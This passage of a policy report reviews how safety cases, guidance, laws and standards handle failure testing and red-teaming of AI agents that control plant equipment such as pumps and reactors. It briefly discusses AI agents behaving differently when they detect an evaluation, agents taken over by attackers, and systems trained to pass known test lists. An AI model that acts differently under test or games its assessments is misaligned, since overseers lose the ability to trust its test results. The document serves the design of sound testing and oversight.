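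The standard example is Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing everyone on board. Fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The Nimrod's safety case, completed the year before the fire, had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

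Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230, as passages quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* show. He complained that the work had become a paperwork exercise, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his advice that safety cases should be about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

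Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at York, defend the method but treat confirmation bias as a credible problem. They reject the criticism that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They also point out that the same questions apply to any other safety activity, and that there is little evidence either way about how well safety cases work.

Leveson's alternative is a prescribed process. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, Leveson argued that engineers who must follow specific steps can't choose which information to give the regulator. Peter Ladkin, another participant, asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft wouldn't have the same bias. A required test is harder to leave out than an optional one, but someone still has to interpret the result. The York guidance lists the lack of accepted standards for testing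 autonomous systems among its main challenges, so operators of AI agents don't yet have a prescribed process to follow.

The operator can still set its own rules for parts of the process. The entry conditions in the table of stages serve as such rules if someone fixes them before the tests begin and the report includes every test, whatever its result. The operator can also pay a reviewer to argue the opposite case. For the pump, the reviewer would assume that the tank has overflowed during the agent's first year and work backwards to possible causes. This might well have revealed, before the red team did, that the ban disappears when the controller restarts.

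## What laws, standards and official guidance require

An operator who deliberately makes an AI agent fail in testing before letting it control a pump is usually doing more than any rule requires. Most official documents on AI in industrial plants are voluntary. The binding ones generally require a safe result but let whoever builds the system choose the tests.

### Guidance for plant operators

The principles published by CISA and eight partner agencies in December 2025 contain the most specific advice on AI in operational technology (OT). The agencies recommend starting with quick, simplified tests on separate equipment, then using more realistic setups with hardware in the loop, and only then testing in production. They also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control when the AI's performance or safety drops too far, and to write procedures for bypassing or replacing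 the AI system. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

This guidance is voluntary, and little of it sets out tests that an agent could fail. It mentions red-teaming in an example about a maintenance-forecasting system that can read plant data but can't send commands. Another example, about predicting generator failures, sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but its only criterion for false alarms is that they be rare. An operator adapting these examples for an agent that moves valves would have to add failure tests and pass criteria.

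In May 2026, six agencies from five countries, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published more cautious guidance on agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out using agents to control a chemical reactor and probably most equipment that could injure someone. However, the document mainly concerns office computing, and it refers readers with operational technology to the nine-agency principles, which allow some active control if a person is in the loop.

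The six agencies recommend more failure tests than the nine did. They recommend red-teaming in an isolated environment, including with several agents at once, and chaos testing, a form of fault injection. They also recommend rehearsing how to contain an agent that an attacker has taken over. Because agents may behave differently when they detect an evaluation, testers should vary the timing of tests, the tools available and whether other agents are present.

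The agencies advise having agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. This is sensible for an agent that approves invoices, but it doesn't transfer well to physical equipment. If an agent running a furnace's cooling pump stops, the furnace could overheat.

ASD's ACSC and its partners also acknowledge that current evaluation methods are weak. They say reliable validation of an agent's security is "nearly impossible" because results can depend on small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use. They recommend supplementing tests with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in the interactions between components. It could catch problems like the reactor heater left on after both agents had stopped as instructed.

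In the United States, NIST plans a profile of its voluntary AI risk framework for critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley write that it will address resistance to attack and rigorous testing, and their examples include robots with predictable fail-safe controllers. There are no tests to follow yet. NIST's *Concept Note* page, last updated in April 2026, invites operators and suppliers to help write the profile. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page mentions only the concept note and says the framework is being revised. The draft update of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), released in September, adds material on water systems and freight rail, but the announced changes don't mention AI.

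### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding and places its strictest testing duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. A utility that builds an agent for its own use is also a provider.

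Article 9 of the EU AI Act, one of the three articles that matter most for failure testing, requires the provider to test the system before it goes into service, against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance. The provider chooses the thresholds. For an agent that controls a tank's pump, one provider might allow one unsafe pump speed in 100 decisions, which takes about 300 failure-free trials to support, while another might allow one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000. The thresholds have to suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could object to the looser threshold, but the article sets no numerical limit.

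Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people supervising the system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article doesn't set a time limit or require anyone to measure the stopping time, so a stop that takes 110 seconds on a tank that overflows in 100 could look acceptable in the documents.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults and errors, and to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one optional way to achieve this. None of the three articles names fault injection or red-teaming, although it's hard to see how a provider could show resilience to faults without injecting some.

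The Act does require adversarial testing in Article 55, which applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. A plant's agent may run on a model covered by Article 55, but the developer tests the model for large-scale risks before anyone connects it to the plant's equipment, so the results show little about what a hijacked agent could do there.

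The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 but have been postponed. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that in June the EU approved the delay because of doubts about whether companies and regulators were ready. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July, days before the original deadline, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices.

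According to Legal 500, the Act also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market or enter service before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives operators a reason to install an agent in November 2027 instead of January 2028. It could also discourage them from making an old agent safer, because a significant redesign would bring it under the Act. Agents change often, so the exemption's reach will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

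It's also unclear which agents count as safety components. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which would seem to cover an agent that could overfill a tank of solvent. But the recitals, the explanatory text at the start of the Act, describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and aren't needed for it to function. That description fits an AI model that monitors water pressure and raises an alarm better than an agent that runs the pump. On this narrower reading, the Act would require testing for the monitoring model but not for the agent.

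### Machines, vehicles and weapons

Factory robots fall under the EU Machinery Regulation. The Digital Omnibus removed machinery and its AI safety components from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. The article gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and doesn't apply the emergency brake. It argues that manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but that these can't replace legal protection.

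The legal gap on failure testing is smaller than the article suggests. Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, a fault in a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, and control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create one. An outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. However, the regulation doesn't prescribe fault injection or red-teaming, and manufacturers could argue that a model frozen after training no longer evolves and so doesn't need the outside assessment. The assessment also covers only AI that performs a safety function, so an agent that steers a robot arm behind an independent light curtain may not need it. That is reasonable if the curtain really is independent.

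Rules for automated driving come closer to requiring a demonstration. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The approval authority must simulate a fault in at least one unit of the system and check the response. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system must ordinarily wait at least ten seconds before starting a manoeuvre to stop the car. The regulation excludes checks of several simultaneous failures, so it would not have revealed a problem like Cruise's, which needed several things to go wrong at once. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that relies on safety cases.

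Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, governs the department's autonomous weapons but doesn't bind other users of AI. It requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, which amounts to red-teaming, though the directive doesn't use that term. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area must break it off or ask an operator before continuing. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before use, and developers must retest after changes to check that safety features still work. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so a military robot that moves fuel or ammunition around a depot could be exempt from tests that an armed one would need.

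### Standards for functional safety

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them compulsory, as often happens in process industries. IEC 61508, the functional safety standard behind the SIL grades, recommends deliberately inserting faults into hardware that relies on detecting most of its own failures. Its software part, from 2010, advises against using AI to correct faults in functions at SIL 2 or above. Engineers can apply the standard in full to a tank's independent float switch, for example, but it doesn't help them decide how far to trust the AI agent.

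ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and safety functions, gives information and sets no requirements. It classifies AI by use, from AI that makes decisions within a safety function to AI that is separated well enough to have no effect on one. It also classifies the technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it fully, partly or not at all. Those standards might fully cover a small, fixed model, but they probably can't cover a large language model at all. Moving an agent out of the safety function is therefore likely to achieve more than improving its test scores. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this framework into requirements.

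In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It ties the level of scrutiny to the consequences of a failure and to how independently the AI acts. The paper offers principles and doesn't change any country's licensing rules, so it adds no compulsory failure test.

### Where no demonstration is required

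Some American states have started to regulate AI in infrastructure directly. When a critical AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act requires the operator to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework such as NIST's. But the Act requires this policy after deployment, so an operator could comply without testing anything beforehand.

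The table compares the instruments by the tests of failure or attack that they name.

| Instrument | Who has to follow it | Tests of failure or attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-agency principles for OT | Nobody | Red-teaming, and staged testing with hardware in the loop |
| Six-agency guidance on agents | Nobody | Red-teaming, chaos testing, rehearsed incident response |
| NIST's planned profile | Nobody | None yet |
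| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers, from December 2027 for infrastructure | None by name |
| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Their developers | Adversarial testing of the model |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Mainly manufacturers, from January 2027 | None by name |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Carmakers seeking approval under it | A simulated fault in at least one unit |
| Directive 3000.09 | US Department of Defense | Realistic tests against adaptive opponents |
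| Montana's Act | Operators of critical infrastructure | None |
| IEC 61508 | Anyone bound by a contract or sector rule | Fault insertion for some hardware |

None of these requires a US water company to test an agent by deliberately causing a failure before connecting it to pumps. The AI Act does not require this of European water companies before December 2027, and it may not require it after that if the agent is already running by then or doesn't count as a safety component.

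Older safety laws fill part of the gap. US process safety management rules, for example, require plants that hold large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals to have a written procedure for managing changes and to carry out a safety review before starting up a significantly modified process. A careful reviewer would check what happens when the agent freezes, but the rules date from 1992 and don't specifically require this. Plants with smaller quantities or less dangerous chemicals may not need the review at all.

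Groups of agents are the least regulated. The six-agency guidance suggests red-teaming several agents together, but no binding rule in the table requires a plant to show that it can stop all its agents at once and keep the process safe. The stand-down drill that would test this is only a proposal.

### Fixed tests or stated goals

A legislator who wanted to close these gaps would first have to choose between prescribing tests and prescribing results. UN Regulation No. 157 prescribes some tests, and an inspector can tell whether a carmaker has passed them. The AI Act sets goals such as resilience, which can apply to technology invented after the law passed, but a provider has to guess how much resilience is enough. Technical standards were supposed to help with this, and their late arrival was one reason for the postponement. According to Legal 500, the new dates don't depend on whether the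 standards are ready, so providers may still have to guess in 2027.

The usual objection to fixed tests is that developers will train their systems to pass them. Suppose a rule lists 20 emergencies, and an agent handles only 80% of all realistic emergencies correctly. If its developer knows the 20 in advance, the agent can learn those and pass every time. If an assessor instead draws 20 at random from a large pool that the developer hasn't seen, the agent's chance of passing them all is

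$$0.8^{20} \approx 1.2\%$$

Choosing the emergencies at random makes the test much harder to prepare for without changing the procedure. Random selection doesn't help if the agent can tell that it is being tested, which is one of the six agencies' concerns. Testers can make the test harder to recognize by presenting the emergencies through the normal plant interfaces, mixed with routine operation.

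Physical safeguards don't have this problem to the same extent. A float switch can't detect that it is being tested, and training the agent doesn't change how fast a valve closes. A manufacturer could still tune a safeguard to the exact test conditions, but an inspector can counter this by varying the flow or the load. Lost communications, frozen output, stale sensor readings and power cuts threaten almost any controller, whatever model it uses, so a list of these faults should go out of date slowly.

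This points to a mixed rule. The law could prescribe a short list of failures that every operator has to stage, with limits based on the process safety time, so that the choice of failures isn't left to the operator's judgement. For resistance to attack, the law could set only a goal, because techniques change every few months and fixed tests would leave red teams repeating attacks that stopped working years ago. The operator would then have to show that its red team had enough skill, time and access.

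### Who judges the evidence

For most AI in critical infrastructure, the AI Act lets the provider assess its own system and declare that it complies. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for self-evolving safety components, and the UN regulation relies on a government approval authority. The Pentagon's senior reviewers belong to the same department that is seeking the weapon.

Self-assessment is quicker than outside assessment, and few assessors understand both machine learning and chemical plants, so requiring one for every agent could create a long queue. The EU's postponement resulted partly from delays in setting up national authorities. But a provider that is assessing its own agent and wants to start selling it has an obvious reason to choose easy tests and to treat a bad result as a faulty trial.

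An outside assessor can also give false assurance. Waymo's remote-assistance programme passed an outside evaluation shortly before the San Francisco blackout overloaded it. The evaluation may have been sound for ordinary conditions, but the published account doesn't mention a test of a city-wide power failure, so it gave no good reason to think the programme could handle one.

Regulators could combine the two by letting the operator run every test and having an outside assessor repeat a random sample. For example, an operator might report 60 safe responses, of which 6 are wrong because of a mistake or a convenient interpretation. If repeating a test always exposes a wrong result, the assessor has a 68% chance of finding at least one of the 6 by repeating 10 tests, and a 92% chance by repeating 20. The operator doesn't know which tests the assessor will choose, so it has a reason to run all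 of them properly. Repeating tests can't cover an emergency that nobody included, so the assessor should also be free to add a few tests.

For a tank of clean water, an operator's declaration with occasional inspections is probably enough. The case for an outside witness at the physical trials is much stronger when a single missed fault could kill someone, because those trials are few.

### One approval or repeated ones

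Approving a system once is simple, but the approval goes out of date as the system changes. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start don't count as substantial. It matters who decides whether a change is substantial, because a supplier may regard a new version of its language model as routine maintenance, and the operator may not hear about it until the agent behaves differently.

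A rule needs to require renewal of the approval both every year and after any declared change. A new model should lead to tests of the agent, and the yearly renewal to tests of the stops and valves. If a supplier updates its model every month and the operator renews the approval only in January, 11 updates a year go unchecked. Renewal only after a declared change would miss a valve that has rusted since the last test.

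The main argument against this is that frequent retesting discourages useful updates, including security fixes. This argument has some force if every change triggers a full test campaign, but much less if the repeated tests are mostly automatic, like the simulated pump decisions. For an urgent fix, the rule could let the operator move the agent back to giving advice, install the fix at once and restore the agent's control after the tests. A person or the ordinary controller would keep the process running in the meantime.

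### Cost and delay

Legal scholars and companies have complained that existing duties are too heavy. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Digital Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and provided more time. A compulsory demonstration would add to the burden. Staging 299 emergency trips at ten minutes each takes about 50 hours on a rig, and trials on the plant may also interrupt production.

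Whether that is worth paying depends on the possible harm. Suppose a test campaign costs €50,000 and has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause an accident. If engineers can fix the fault cheaply, the campaign pays for itself when the accident would cost more than

$$\frac{50{,}000}{0.05} = €1\ \text{million}$$

An overflowing water tank would rarely cost that much, but a fire at a solvent store easily could. The 5% is an assumption, and nobody has good data for it because few plants publish their test results. Still, the calculation supports scaling the requirement to the hazard, with a few basic stop tests for small equipment and a full test campaign where people could die.

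Company size is a poor measure of hazard. According to Mondaq, the Digital Omnibus extends simplified documentation and proportionate assessment procedures to many firms with fewer than 750 employees. That saves paperwork for firms with few compliance staff, but a chemical plant with 60 employees can have a more dangerous reactor than one with 6,000. Suppliers could help small firms in another way, by testing the agent and a standard interlock once for all their customers, so that each plant would only have to check its own wiring, valves and stopping times.

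Delay can also reduce safety if the agent would run the equipment more safely than the current operators or controller. This argument is serious in the case of driver assistance, because human error in driving kills many people every year. For a plant that already runs safely with a conventional controller, the likely loss is some energy savings. In either case, the claim that the agent is safer needs evidence, including results from failure tests. The plant can also get some of the benefit early by using the agent's advice while testing continues, as ENEOS did.
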